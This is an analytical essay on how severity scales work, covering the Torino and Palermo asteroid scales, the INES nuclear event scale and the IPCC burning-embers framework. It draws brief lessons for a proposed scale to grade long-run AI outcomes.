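This advice depends on how soon the encounter is, which doesn't affect an asteroid's rating. In December 2004 the asteroid Apophis reached level 4, the highest rating so far, for a possible impact in 2029. In January 2025 the asteroid 2024 YR4 reached level 3 for a possible impact in 2032. Under the revised wording, only 2024 YR4 merited public attention, despite its lower rating, because Apophis's encounter was still more than 24 years away.

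### The rise and fall of 2024 YR4

An ATLAS survey telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after it passed the Earth. All three centres that monitor impact risks soon found that it might return and hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. By 30 December the probability of impact was about 0.1 per cent and the asteroid was at level 1. This was only slightly unusual, since asteroids reach level 1 a few times a year, according to Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues (2026) in *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*.

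On 27 January the probability passed 1 per cent and the asteroid went straight from level 1 to level 3. Level 2 doesn't exist for an object of under 100 megatons, because the middle line lies above 1 per cent at that energy. Two days later, the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), which also uses 1 per cent as its threshold for notifying governments, issued its first official notice of a potential impact.

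NASA's estimate of the impact probability reached 3.1 per cent on 18 February. ESA's estimate peaked at 2.8 per cent, and *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* reports that observations from the Very Large Telescope halved it the next day. The probability fell below 1 per cent on 20 February, according to NASA's review of the lessons learned (NASA, 2025). IAWN (2025) put it at 0.004 per cent in its closing notice of 24 February, and the asteroid was back at level 0.

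In a false alarm, the estimated chance of a collision normally rises and then suddenly falls. Suppose the asteroid will cross the Earth's path somewhere along a strip two million kilometres long, with every point equally likely, and the Earth lies within the strip. The Earth is about 13,000 km wide, so the chance of a collision is 0.65 per cent. If new observations halve the strip and the Earth is still inside it, the chance doubles to 1.3 per cent. If the strip shrinks to 400,000 km and still includes the Earth, the chance is 3.25 per cent. Once further observations exclude the Earth from the strip, the chance drops to zero. In the real case, the probability similarly rose from 1.2 to 3.1 per cent between 27 January and 18 February, as the uncertainty in the asteroid's closest distance shrank from about 1.6 million km either way to under half a million.

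A rise in an asteroid's impact probability from 0.1 to 1 to 3 per cent is no reason to expect a further rise, because the latest figure already includes the observations that caused the earlier increases. At 3.1 per cent, about 31 of every 32 asteroids with the same data would miss. Binzel complained that reporters call it a mistake when astronomers withdraw such a warning, although a one-in-fifty forecast should end in a miss 49 times out of 50.

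The alert over Apophis twenty years earlier had followed a similar course, but faster. Micheli and colleagues put its peak impact probability at almost 3 per cent, about the same as for 2024 YR4. Apophis reached level 4 because it is about 375 metres across, against 60 for 2024 YR4, and so has more than 200 times the volume. The alert ended after a few days, when astronomers found archive images of it from three months before its discovery. They also searched the archives for 2024 YR4, and the best candidates were four frames from September 2016 covering the part of the sky where an asteroid on a collision course would have been. They could not see it there, but it would have been too faint for its absence to rule out a collision. Micheli and colleagues count 504 observations from 63 stations over the whole campaign.

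After astronomers ruled out an impact on the Earth, 2024 YR4 still had a chance of hitting the Moon on the same day in 2032. When the asteroid faded from view, that chance was about 4.3 per cent, higher than it had ever been for the Earth. *Observation Timelines for the Potential Lunar Impact of Asteroid 2024 YR4* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the collision would release about 6.5 megatons, dig a crater a kilometre wide and throw some debris towards the Earth. If the Torino scale covered the Moon, that probability and energy would have put the asteroid back at level 3. The scale covers only impacts on the Earth, so the asteroid stayed at 0, although debris from the Moon could have threatened satellites. Designers have to decide what a scale is meant to protect as well as how it grades harm.

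Later observations also ruled out an impact on the Moon. In February 2026 the James Webb Space Telescope detected the asteroid when it was far too faint for any telescope on the ground. De Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026), in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, used the images to predict that it will pass about 22,900 km from the Moon's centre, give or take 800 km. They also ruled out any impact on the Earth for the next hundred years. Deen and Lam (2026), in *2024 YR4*, reported faint possible sightings in survey images from 2016 that imply a distance of about 22,000 km. If the sightings are real, the data needed to predict the miss were already in the archives.

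### The Palermo scale

Impact specialists also use a continuous measure, the Palermo scale, which Chesley and colleagues proposed. It compares an asteroid with the background hazard, meaning the risk from random impacts of at least the same energy:

- PS = log₁₀(p / (f_B × T))
- f_B = 0.03 × E^(−0.8) a year

T is the number of years until the possible impact, and f_B is how often impacts of at least energy E happen on average. A value of 0 means that the asteroid is as dangerous as the background risk from now until the possible impact. A value of +1 means it is ten times as dangerous, and −2 means a hundredth as dangerous. The ratio inside the logarithm can also be read as the expected energy from this asteroid divided by the expected energy, over the same period, from random impacts between roughly half and twice its size.

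The calculation for 2024 YR4 at its peak requires a mass and a speed. NASA's risk table listed an estimated mass of 2.2 × 10⁸ kg. The version of the table that R&D World printed lists a speed of 13.26 km/s relative to the Earth, before the Earth's gravity accelerates the asteroid. The Earth's escape velocity is 11.18 km/s.

- speed at impact = √(13.26² + 11.18²) ≈ 17.3 km/s
- E = ½ × mass × speed² ≈ 3.3 × 10¹⁶ joules ≈ 7.9 megatons
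- f_B = 0.03 × 7.9^(−0.8) ≈ 0.0057 a year, or one such impact every 170 years or so
- T = 7.84 years, so f_B × T ≈ 0.045
- PS = log₁₀(0.031 / 0.045) ≈ −0.16

NASA published a Palermo scale value of −0.18 for 2024 YR4. An energy 5 per cent lower would account for the difference. Even at its highest rating, the asteroid posed only about two thirds of the background risk, which is the long-run average risk from all asteroids and comets with at least as much energy.

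The figure of −0.18 was less precise than it looks. In February 2025 astronomers knew only that the asteroid was probably between 40 and 90 metres wide. Assuming the same density and speed, its energy could have been from 3 to 35 megatons and its Palermo value from about −0.5 to +0.35, so they couldn't tell whether the risk was above or below the background level. The Torino level was 3 across the whole range. When the inputs are this uncertain, a broad tier can reflect the uncertainty better than a precise figure.

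The two scales also moved at different times:

| Date | Probability | Torino level | Palermo value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 December 2024 | 0.096% | 1 | −1.73 |
| 24 January 2025 | 0.91% | 1 | −0.69 |
| 27 January 2025 | 1.2% | 3 | −0.57 |
| 18 February 2025 | 3.1% | 3 | −0.18 |
| 19 February 2025 | 1.5% | 3 | −0.51 |

Between 30 December and 24 January the probability rose more than ninefold, but the Torino level stayed at 1. Over the next three days the probability rose by about a third and the level jumped to 3. This pattern looks arbitrary as a description of the danger, but less so as a trigger, because the jump came at the same 1 per cent threshold at which IAWN alerts governments.

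### Why specialists wanted a different scale

Chesley and colleagues thought the Torino scale suited the public but had three faults for their own work. One was that the date of the impact doesn't affect the level, so a possible impact in 90 days gets the same level as an otherwise identical one in 90 years. If the possible impact of 2024 YR4 had been 78 years away instead of 7.8, its Palermo value would have been 1 lower, but its Torino level would still have been 3.

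They also objected to whole numbers. Two asteroids at the same level may lie far apart on the chart, while two nearly identical ones may fall on opposite sides of a boundary. Neighbouring regions of the chart don't always have consecutive numbers either, as the jump from 1 to 3 showed. And because Torino levels are ordinal, they can't be added. The data available in early 1998 allowed eight possible impacts by 1997 XF11 between 2039 and 2048, five of them at level 1. The convention is to report only the highest level. Specialists can add the ratios behind the Palermo values, which gave the eight impacts a combined value of −0.34, compared with −0.45 for the worst one alone.

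The remaining fault was that so many objects score 0, including anything under one megaton, however likely it is to hit. The asteroid that exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia in 2013 had about half a megaton of energy and injured around 1,500 people, but it would have been level 0 even if astronomers had known for certain that it was coming. Specialists need to rank the objects at level 0 to decide which deserve scarce telescope time. Chesley and colleagues accepted that the same simplifications help when the audience is large and diverse.

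The specialists still divided their continuous measure into tiers. Chesley and colleagues suggested that values above 0 should concern the public, values between −2 and 0 should be of moderate interest to it, and values between −5 and −3 were for professionals only. People who have to act on a continuous measure tend to need a few cutoffs, even if they can compare two cases without them.

Binzel argued that the public needed a separate scale because a Palermo value needs a scientist to interpret it. He compared the Torino scale to a "decoder ring", because anyone can look up a level and read what it means. But Palermo values also reached the public. In July 2002 the monitoring centres posted routine calculations showing that an asteroid called 2002 NT7 might hit the Earth in 2019. Its Palermo value was the first above 0. Mulligan and Chapman, in *Communicating about Cosmic Catastrophes*,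 describe how British and American news media seized on this "first", although the asteroid was near the boundary between 0 and 1 on the Torino scale. They compare this to calling an air crash in 2001 the worst transport disaster of the century. CNN switched to the Torino level within hours, but much of the later coverage remained confused. Astronomers ruled out the impact within days.

The public Torino scale and the technical Palermo scale can rank two asteroids in opposite orders without either being wrong. ESA (2025) lists 2002 NT7 at +0.18 in its table of the highest Palermo values on record, while 2024 YR4 reached only −0.18, mostly because it is small. Yet 2002 NT7 was at Torino level 1 and 2024 YR4 at level 3.

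Mulligan and Chapman suggested reconciling the scales by defining the Torino level as the Palermo value plus 2.5, rounded to a whole number. They expected this to change few important ratings. The formula gives the correct level for Apophis, 4, but it would have put 2024 YR4 at level 2 and 2002 NT7 at level 3, reversing their actual order. Their other advice, to follow the example of seismologists, seems more useful. Seismologists have argued for decades about how to measure earthquakes, but they replaced the Richter scale without most people noticing because they kept giving the public a single familiar number. Publishing two scales together is much easier if one is clearly the main scale and the other doesn't appear to compete with it.

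Some critics thought both scales neglected the reliability of the observations. The researcher Benny Peiser told Britt (2005), in *Asteroid Threat Scale Revised*, that this was the central issue, rather than the probability or the size. In 2003, Brian Marsden of the Minor Planet Center, which collects asteroid observations, had proposed a third measure that addressed it, the Purgatorio Ratio. The ratio compares how much of an asteroid's path astronomers have seen with the time left before the possible impact, so a distant threat based on a few nights' data scores low. The media hardly used it. Peiser's point still applies to the levels, since a 1 per cent chance after three nights of observation is likely to change much sooner than one after three months. The revised wording only partly deals with this, by advising people to expect a fall to 0.

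### Likely and small, or unlikely and vast

A single Torino level can cover very different dangers. Chesley and colleagues list two possible impacts that were both at level 1. The object 2000 SG344 had a 1 in 500 chance of hitting the Earth in 2030 with an energy of 1.1 megatons, assuming it was an asteroid and not an old piece of spacecraft. 1997 XF11 had a 1 in 50,000 chance of hitting in 2040 with 240,000 megatons, enough for a global catastrophe. The expected energy of the second was more than two thousand times greater. Most grids that combine probability with severity have this problem. It matters little at level 1, where the advice in both cases is not to worry, but it would matter more if people had to choose between evacuating a region and building a spacecraft to deflect the asteroid.

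The red levels suggest a simple alternative. Since they grade certain collisions by energy alone, astronomers could use them to describe what would happen if the asteroid hit, and state the probability separately:

| Possible impact | Torino level | Probability and severity stated separately |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 SG344 in 2030 | 1 | 0.2% chance of a level 8 impact |
| 1997 XF11 in 2040 | 1 | 0.002% chance of a level 10 impact |
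| 2024 YR4 in 2032, at its peak | 3 | 3.1% chance of a level 8 impact |
| Apophis in 2029, at its peak | 4 | Almost 3% chance of a level 9 impact |

Reporting severity and probability separately tells readers more, but it leaves them to weigh the two numbers, which Binzel wanted to spare them. "Level 8" in a headline might frighten people even if the percentage next to it is tiny. For asteroids, the combined level is a reasonable compromise because specialists largely agree on the probability and expect better data within weeks.

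Neither condition holds for the long-run outcomes of advanced AI, which is a problem for a proposal to grade extinction risk on the Torino model. Forecasters have no orbit to refine, so their probability estimates may stay far apart for years. Two people who agreed on how bad a permanent dictatorship would be could rate it several levels apart because they disagreed about how likely it was.

The Palermo formula would not work well for AI outcomes either. It needs a background rate, and there is no record of AI takeovers to calculate one from. It also divides by the time remaining, which makes distant catastrophes look unimportant. Chesley and colleagues tried it on Eros, a large asteroid with roughly a 5 per cent chance of hitting the Earth over the next few billion years. The expected energy is about ten million megatons, but the Palermo value is only about −2.2. Such a low value is sensible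 for deciding where to point a telescope this month, but a scale for long-run outcomes would need to give a catastrophe the same severity whether it comes in ten years or ten thousand, and state its date and probability separately.

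## Grading an event that has happened: the nuclear event scale

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) runs from 0 to 7, and governments use it to tell the public how serious a nuclear accident or safety failure was. Unlike Torino levels, which rate forecasts, INES levels rate events that have already happened, so nobody has to estimate how likely the event is. The right level can still be hard to determine. After the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi power plant in 2011, Japanese officials took a month to rate it at level 7, the highest. The 1986 Chernobyl accident has the same rating, although it released several times as much radioactive material.

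The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Nuclear Energy Agency developed the scale in 1990, after accidents in the 1980s had attracted media attention around the world. According to the IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009), the designers wanted a scale like those used for earthquakes, so that a rating would mean the same in every country.

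### Three criteria, and the highest decides

Officials rate each event on three criteria:

- **People and the environment:** how much radioactive material escaped, or what doses people received.
- **Barriers and controls:** damage or contamination inside a large facility, such as melted reactor fuel.
- **Defence in depth:** failures of the safeguards that should prevent accidents, even if nobody comes to harm.

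The event's level is the highest of its three ratings. Only the rating for people and the environment can exceed 5, and the rating for defence in depth cannot exceed 3.

| Level | Name | Release (TBq of iodine-131 equivalent) | Examples of other ways to reach the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Major accident | Over about 50,000 | – |
| 6 | Serious accident | About 5,000–50,000 | Radiation kills more than about 30 people |
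| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | About 500–5,000 | Radiation kills more than three people, or much of a reactor's fuel melts |
| 4 | Accident with local consequences | Tens to about 500 | Radiation kills one person |
| 3 | Serious incident | – | Someone suffers radiation burns, or nearly all safeguards fail |
| 2 | Incident | – | A member of the public receives more than 10 millisieverts |
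| 1 | Anomaly | – | A minor safeguard fails |
| 0 | Below scale | – | No safety significance |

A terabecquerel (TBq) is a trillion radioactive decays a second. Some isotopes do far more harm than others, so raters multiply the amount of each by a factor before adding them up. The factor is 1 for iodine-131, 40 for caesium-137, 10,000 for plutonium-239 and effectively 0 for noble gases such as xenon. In one worked example in the manual, which closely resembles the 1957 fire at Windscale in England, a burning reactor releases 500 to 700 TBq of iodine-131 and 20 to 40 TBq of caesium-137. The weighted total is between 500 + 20 × 40 = 1,300 and 700 + 40 × 40 = 2,300, and that whole range is within level 5.

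The upper levels depend mainly on how much radioactive material is released. A good evacuation can keep doses low even after a severe accident, so the accident would look minor if only doses counted.

The scale covers near misses through its defence-in-depth criterion. In most events some equipment or procedure fails while other safeguards hold, and these events would all score 0 if only actual harm counted. At some facilities, raters count the independent layers of safety that remained and consider how bad the accident would have been without them. They can add a level for wider problems such as a poor safety culture. Near misses are capped at level 3 so that they can never outrank an accident, much as an asteroid that might still miss can never reach the red Torino levels. Even a narrowly avoided meltdown near a large city therefore ranks below an accident that kills one worker.

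Taking the highest rating means officials don't have to weigh a death against a melted core, and a low rating on one criterion can't offset a high one on another. Some scales proposed for AI harms use the same rule. The drawback is that very different events end up at the same level, so the level alone doesn't show what kind of harm occurred. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania is at level 5, mainly because much of a reactor core melted, though it caused no immediate deaths. The manual also gives level 5 to a case based on the 1987 accident at Goiânia in Brazil, where scavengers broke open an abandoned radiotherapy machine and four people died. The amount of material released there was only about a hundredth of the cutoff for level 4.

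### How far each level means ten times worse

The designers aimed to make each level about ten times as severe as the one below. The release cutoffs of 500, 5,000 and 50,000 TBq follow this rule exactly, but the cutoffs for deaths don't. One death is enough for level 4, four for level 5 and about 31 for level 6, so the steps are roughly fourfold and eightfold. Deaths beyond that don't raise the rating unless there is also a large release. Defence in depth isn't measured by a single quantity that could increase tenfold, and nothing in the manual suggests that a near miss at level 3 is a tenth as bad as a death at level 4.

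Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, checked the rule against a database of 174 nuclear accidents. They estimated the cost of each accident, including property, evacuation, clean-up and $6 million for every death, and found INES levels for 72 of them. The line that best fits the data is:

- log₁₀(cost in millions of dollars) = 0.64 + 0.43 × INES level

One more level was therefore associated with about 2.7 times the cost (10^0.43). The costs of level 3 and level 4 events were not distinguishable. Among the smaller number of accidents with a release estimate, one more level was associated with about fifty times as much radioactive material. Some of those estimates are disputed, but one step on the scale can evidently correspond to very different multiples depending on what is measured.

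Much of this mismatch arises because the scale combines several criteria. Deaths or core damage can put an accident at level 4 or 5 even if it releases hardly any radioactive material, but level 7 requires a huge release. Designers who promise a fixed ratio between levels should say which quantity it applies to.

### Fukushima's three ratings

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off the Fukushima plant's external power, and the tsunami that followed flooded its backup generators. When the batteries ran out, operators lost the cooling and most of the instruments for monitoring the reactors.

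| Date | Rating | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 13 March | 4 for unit 1 | Early assessment, a day after a hydrogen explosion |
| 18 March | 5 each for units 1, 2 and 3, and 3 for unit 4 | Core damage at units 1 to 3, lost cooling of spent fuel at unit 4 |
| 12 April | 7 for units 1 to 3 together, still 3 for unit 4 | Estimated total release |

The first rating looked low almost at once. On 14 March the French nuclear regulator argued for level 5 or 6, according to Merrifield (2011), in *Was Fukushima Rated Correctly on INES?*. The IAEA's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Update Log* (2011) attributes the level 5 ratings of 18 March to core damage, which cannot justify a higher level on its own. Officials could not go higher without an estimate of the radioactive release, however bad they suspected the accident was. The public took "level 5" as a judgement of the whole accident, but it was a minimum.

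The estimates that led to level 7 appear in METI's *INES (the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale) Rating on the Events* (2011), a briefing from Japan's industry ministry. One came from the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), then the country's nuclear regulator, and the other from a separate government commission:

| Release (TBq) | NISA estimate | Commission estimate | Chernobyl |
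|---|---|---|---|
| Iodine-131 | 130,000 | 150,000 | 1,800,000 |
| Caesium-137 | 6,100 | 12,000 | 85,000 |
| Caesium-137 × 40 | 240,000 | 480,000 | 3,400,000 |
| Total, iodine-131 equivalent | 370,000 | 630,000 | 5,200,000 |

NISA estimated its total from an analysis of the reactors, while the commission used measurements in the environment. The totals differed by a factor of 1.7, but both were far above the cutoff of 50,000. Treating the three reactors as one event probably didn't affect the level either, since even a third of the lower total would exceed the cutoff.

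Many people took the new rating to mean that the accident was getting worse. The Atomic Energy Society of Japan's *Comments on INES level 7 tentative estimation for Fukushima-Daiichi Accident* explained that nothing at the plant had changed in the preceding days and that radiation around it was gradually falling. Merrifield, a former American nuclear regulator, thought that officials should have raised the rating a week or two earlier and that the delay increased the alarm. Japanese officials could not tell people in advance that the rating would probably fall, as astronomers could when they expected 2024 YR4 to drop to level 0.

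The IAEA's advice on provisional ratings changed after Fukushima. In the 2008 edition of its manual, the IAEA expected raters to use what had happened so far if a large release was still possible. Under that approach, ratings tend to rise as an accident unfolds. The IAEA's *The Use of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* (2014) advises raters to use their best judgement of the final outcome, which makes a provisional rating closer to a forecast. It also warns that repeated revisions in either direction damage trust.

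It would be better to state a minimum, as the same guidance suggests. In the first days at Fukushima, the complete loss of cooling already justified level 3 for defence in depth, while the rating for core damage could have been anywhere from 0 to 5 and the rating for the release anywhere from 0 to 7. Officials could have announced "at least level 3" and, once they knew that fuel had melted, "at least level 5". Because the highest rating on any criterion sets the overall level, news about the other criteria can raise such a minimum but never lower it. The later move to 7 would then have been consistent with the earlier statement and made it more precise.

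A similar minimum grade could help people judge a long-run outcome before it is settled. If an AI-assisted regime took over the world, raters could grade the harm it had already done and add "at least" until they knew whether the regime would last.

### The same level as Chernobyl

By the 2011 estimates, Chernobyl released 8 to 14 times as much radioactivity as Fukushima. Lower on the scale, a difference that large usually puts two accidents on different levels, but both of these are level 7, which covers every release above 50,000 TBq. Chernobyl's release was about 100 times that cutoff. An extra level starting at 500,000 TBq would have separated the two accidents on NISA's estimate but not on the commission's, so adding levels helps only if raters can measure releases accurately enough to use them.

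Merrifield, who then worked for an engineering group with nuclear business, concluded that level 7 might be too high for Fukushima. He noted that Chernobyl had released ten times as much radioactive material, that its debris had spread over a much larger area, and that the Soviet authorities had been slower to evacuate people and to stop them eating contaminated food. These are good reasons to call Chernobyl worse, but they don't show that Japan misapplied the scale. Fukushima's release was seven times the cutoff for level 7, which puts it at that level however well the authorities protected people afterwards. His complaint is about the criteria, and he suggested that the IAEA reconsider them.

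The order of the two accidents reverses if they are ranked by cost. Wheatley and colleagues put the cost of Fukushima at roughly $165 billion and that of Chernobyl at about $30 billion. On their fitted line, a level 7 accident would cost about $4.5 billion, and Fukushima would be level 10.6. That figure shouldn't be taken too literally, because it extends a rough line well beyond the end of the scale, and Wheatley and colleagues acknowledge that INES isn't meant to measure money. Costs also depend on the price of land, how many people the government moves and which power stations it shuts down. Still, the figure shows how much a closed top tier can hide. The most costly accident in the database accounts for nearly 60 per cent of the total cost of all 174, but its rating can't show that it stands out.

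The IAEA's 2014 guidance includes an answer for journalists who ask why two level 7 accidents can have such different consequences. The answer is that the level reflects how much radioactive material escaped, not the wind, the population density or the success of the evacuation. That is accurate, but it doesn't address the tenfold difference in the releases. Japan's Ministry of the Environment (2013), in reference material updated in 2024, still describes Fukushima's rating as "equivalent to the level of" Chernobyl. The statement is correct, but a reader could easily conclude from it that the accidents were equally bad.

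If designers of a scale for long-run outcomes can't set an upper limit on the top tier, they can at least require raters to state how far an outcome lies beyond the cutoff. Japan did something similar when it announced the level 7 rating for Fukushima and said in the same announcement that the radioactive release was "approximately 10 percent" of Chernobyl's.

### A continuous scale for releases

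The geophysicist David Smythe thought Fukushima had shown that INES was unfit for purpose. Smythe (2011), in *An objective nuclear accident magnitude scale*, objected that it is a crude ranking with nothing above level 7, and that its designers intended it for public relations, not science. His most serious objection was that it confuses magnitude with intensity, which seismologists keep separate, because an INES level may reflect a release, a dose or a failed cooling system. Smythe's alternative, the Nuclear Accident Magnitude Scale (NAMS), measures only what escapes into the atmosphere:

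- M = log₁₀(20R)

R is the release, in TBq of iodine-131 equivalent. A tenfold increase in the release adds 1 to the magnitude, and there is no upper limit. At the INES cutoffs of 500, 5,000 and 50,000 TBq, the formula gives 4, 5 and 6. For Fukushima, it gives 6.9 with NISA's first estimate and 7.5 with a later one of about 1.6 million TBq.

| Accident | INES level | NAMS magnitude |
|---|---|---|
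| Chernobyl, 1986 | 7 | 8.0 |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | 5 | 7.9 |
| Fukushima Daiichi, 2011 | 7 | 7.5 |
| Kyshtym, Soviet Union, 1957 | 6 | 7.3 |
| Windscale fire, 1957 | 5 | 4.6 |
| Tokaimura, Japan, 1999 | 4 | 1.6 |

NAMS separates Chernobyl from Fukushima, which INES can't do. But it gives a very low value to Tokaimura, where radiation inside a fuel plant killed two workers but little escaped. Using the magnitude to judge deaths, or the INES level to judge contamination, would mislead a reader.

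The formula is also only as objective as the release estimates it uses. The official figure for Three Mile Island is 370,000 TBq, but Smythe argues in his *Appendix* (2011) that the authorities greatly underreported the release, and he uses a figure ten times higher. Even the official figure gives a magnitude of 6.9. But the release was mostly noble gases, which the IAEA's method counts as effectively zero, so that method would give a much lower magnitude. For Kyshtym, Smythe's sources range from 74,000 to 1,850,000 TBq, or 6.2 to 7.6 on his scale. The IAEA manual's example of an exploding waste tank, which appears to be the same accident, is at level 6 and so has a magnitude of 6 at most.

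These disputes affect Smythe's finding that the four largest accidents all had NAMS magnitudes of at least 7.3, while the next largest had only 5.2. In his summary, *Nuclear accidents*, he suggests that an accident may run out of control once it passes a certain point. Wheatley and colleagues tested the pattern and found it statistically significant (p = 0.04). A real gap between ordinary and runaway accidents would be an ideal place for a cutoff, for the same reason that separate clusters of long-run outcomes would suit tiers. But if Kyshtym belongs at 6 or below and Three Mile Island far lower, Kyshtym falls into the gap and Three Mile Island also leaves the top group. Only Chernobyl and Fukushima would then remain, which is too few to establish a pattern.

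### Who assigns the ratings

The country where an event happens rates it, and participation is voluntary. Almost 80 states have appointed national officers for the purpose, according to the European Nuclear Society. Often the plant's operator proposes a level and the regulator approves it. The IAEA advises on the method.

The people who know the most about an event tend to have an interest in how it is rated. The IAEA acknowledges that operators may feel pressure to rate an event too low and regulators to rate it too high. It also warns that this pressure grows when companies use ratings to measure performance, and that people can waste a lot of time arguing over whether a trivial event is level 0 or level 1. At Fukushima, the regulator, NISA, had its own conflict of interest because it was under the industry ministry (Kyodo News, *Japan ups Fukushima nuke crisis severity to 7, same as Chernobyl*,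 2011), which also promoted nuclear power.

The IAEA is an intergovernmental body that inspects nuclear sites, so Smythe is unfair to call it "essentially a trade association". But its statute does give it the aim of expanding the peaceful use of atomic energy, and Wheatley and colleagues advise against taking the objectivity of INES data for granted. They found ratings for 74 per cent of the western European accidents in their database but only 20 per cent of the North American ones, so a country with few rated accidents may be safe or may just not rate them. Similarly, Britain's Sellafield site appears often in the records. Smythe suggests that it may have kept unusually careful records, had more accidents than other sites, or both, while other sites reported too few.

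Rating each event separately can also miss a problem that builds up over time. Pashby (2026), in *Thirty six incidents reported at Hartlepool nuclear power plant since 2025*, reports that the operator of this British plant rated 35 of 36 incidents "without safety significance", the same phrase that INES uses for level 0. The regulator had already placed the plant under closer scrutiny, partly because of the number of incidents, and increased that scrutiny again in March 2026.

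The IAEA strongly recommends that other countries refrain from "second guessing" a rating during an accident, since they lack detailed information and conflicting numbers may confuse the public. That is reasonable advice for the first few hours. But in March 2011 the French regulator came closer to the eventual rating than Japanese officials did. One case doesn't prove that outsiders judge better, but it suggests that a scale shouldn't depend on other countries withholding their own ratings.

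Published criteria give some protection against biased raters. Anyone can multiply Japan's caesium figure by 40, add the iodine and confirm that the total is well into level 7. The IAEA says a plant operator may know the most but not be the most trusted, and an AI developer that graded its own incidents would be in much the same position. Outsiders could check its rating only if the developer had to publish the evidence for each criterion along with the level.

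### What INES was built for, and what it leaves out

Defenders of INES can reply to many of these criticisms that it was never meant to rank disasters. The IAEA manual describes it as a communication tool for helping engineers, journalists and the public quickly understand how much an event matters. The manual says that nobody should use INES to compare the safety of countries or companies, or to decide whether to evacuate. This defence is convincing for the small events that account for most INES ratings. People near a plant can understand from "Level 1 of 7" that they have little to worry about, even if they don't know what a logarithm is.

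The defence is weaker for the largest accidents. The Level 7 rating failed to communicate clearly, because it confused people about whether Fukushima was getting worse and whether it was as bad as Chernobyl. The public will also use a numbered scale to rank disasters, whatever the manual says, because the numbers put events in order of severity.

Revisions since then have been modest. IAEA (2018) describes a meeting at which delegates from 51 countries reviewed a new draft of the manual, with updated technical data, clearer terminology and a chapter on communicating with the public. The description mentions no level above 7. *The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)*, a page from Australia's radiation regulator, ARPANSA, directs users to the 2008 edition.

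In October 2026, a fire at the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina caused an unfiltered release of radioactive material. Officials declared the second-highest level of emergency, although they detected no contamination outside the affected facility (Hassel and Beeson, 2026, *Nuclear emergency warning after radioactive material released in fire at nuke site*). That level is an emergency class, which guides the response to what might still happen. It does not mean level 6, the second-highest of the seven INES levels. An event can have a high emergency class and a low INES level, and according to the IAEA manual, the two should not be confused.

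*IAEA warning after drone hits used fuel facility near Chernobyl* (nuclear-news, 2026) reports that a drone badly damaged a building at a spent fuel store in June. INES is for civil safety and isn't intended for security events, so an attack like this may get no level, even if an accidental explosion with the same effects would. That exclusion makes sense for a scale that regulators use to discuss equipment and procedures. A severity scale for AI outcomes could not exclude deliberate acts, because a dictatorship that someone set up on purpose with AI would be as bad as one that came about by accident.

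## Grading several kinds of loss side by side: the IPCC reasons for concern

INES reduces three criteria to one level by taking the highest. Climate harms are even more varied, from dying coral reefs to failed harvests and collapsing ice sheets. Since 2001, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has sorted climate risks into five categories, called reasons for concern, and graded each separately rather than combining them into one level.

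The 1992 United Nations climate convention commits governments to preventing "dangerous" human interference with the climate but doesn't define the word. Scientists can't define it alone, because the definition depends partly on what people value. The reasons for concern give governments graded information and leave them to decide what counts as dangerous.

### Five columns and four levels

The five reasons for concern are:

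- unique and threatened systems, such as coral reefs, mountain glaciers, and the Arctic and its Indigenous peoples
- extreme weather events, such as heatwaves, droughts and coastal floods
- the distribution of impacts, meaning harm that falls mostly on particular regions or groups
- global aggregate impacts, meaning worldwide totals of money, lives or species lost
- large-scale singular events, meaning abrupt and sometimes irreversible changes such as the disintegration of an ice sheet

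In the diagram known as the "burning embers", each reason for concern is a column, and the vertical axis is the rise in global temperature since 1850–1900. The colour of a column changes with height from white through yellow and red to purple. The IPCC's *Key Risks across Sectors and Regions*, a chapter of the Sixth Assessment Report, defines the levels roughly as follows:

| Level | Colour | Definition |
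|---|---|---|
| Undetectable | White | No impacts that scientists can detect and attribute to climate change |
| Moderate | Yellow | Impacts that they can detect and attribute with at least medium confidence |
| High | Red | Severe and widespread impacts |
| Very high | Purple | Very high risk of severe impacts that are largely irreversible or come from persistent hazards, with limited ability to adapt |

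Experts decide whether a risk is high by considering the magnitude of the consequences, their likelihood, their timing, and how well people or ecosystems could respond. Magnitude includes whether the harm is irreversible, whether it might suddenly accelerate past a threshold, and whether it could spread to other systems.

The three boundaries between levels depend on different things. The lowest depends mainly on evidence, so a better statistical method could turn part of a column from white to yellow even if the harm stayed the same. The middle boundary depends on severity. The highest adds irreversibility and the limits of adaptation, which makes it the closest of the three to lock-in. But purple doesn't mean existential catastrophe. *The existential risk space of climate change* reports that neither the term nor the concept appeared in the IPCC's Fifth Assessment, and that the special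 reports that followed hardly used them.

An ember shows how bad a risk would be at a given temperature, but not how likely the world is to reach that temperature, which readers can get from a separate graph of emissions scenarios. This is similar to stating an asteroid's probability and severity separately. The separation is incomplete, however, because the likelihood of harm at a given temperature is one of the criteria for the risk levels. A column may be red at 2 °C because severe harm is nearly certain there, or because there is some chance of enormous harm.

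### Boundaries drawn as ranges

Torino levels change at exact values, as when 2024 YR4 rose two levels when its chance of impact passed 1 per cent. IPCC experts instead give each boundary as a range of temperatures, with a best estimate and a level of confidence. On the diagram, the colours fade into each other over that range. The IPCC's *Key Risks across Sectors and Regions Chapter 16 Supplementary Material* lists the values from the Sixth Assessment. In this table, each best estimate in °C is followed by the range and the experts' confidence.

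| Reason for concern | Undetectable to moderate | Moderate to high | High to very high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique and threatened systems | 0.5 (0.4–0.7), very high confidence | 0.9 (0.7–1.2), very high confidence | 1.5 (1.2–2.0), high confidence |
| Extreme weather events | 0.5 (0.5–0.7), very high confidence | 1.2 (1.0–1.5), high confidence | 2.0 (1.8–2.5), medium confidence |
| Distribution of impacts | 0.8 (0.7–1.0), high confidence | 1.8 (1.5–2.0), medium confidence | 3.0 (2.0–3.5), medium confidence |
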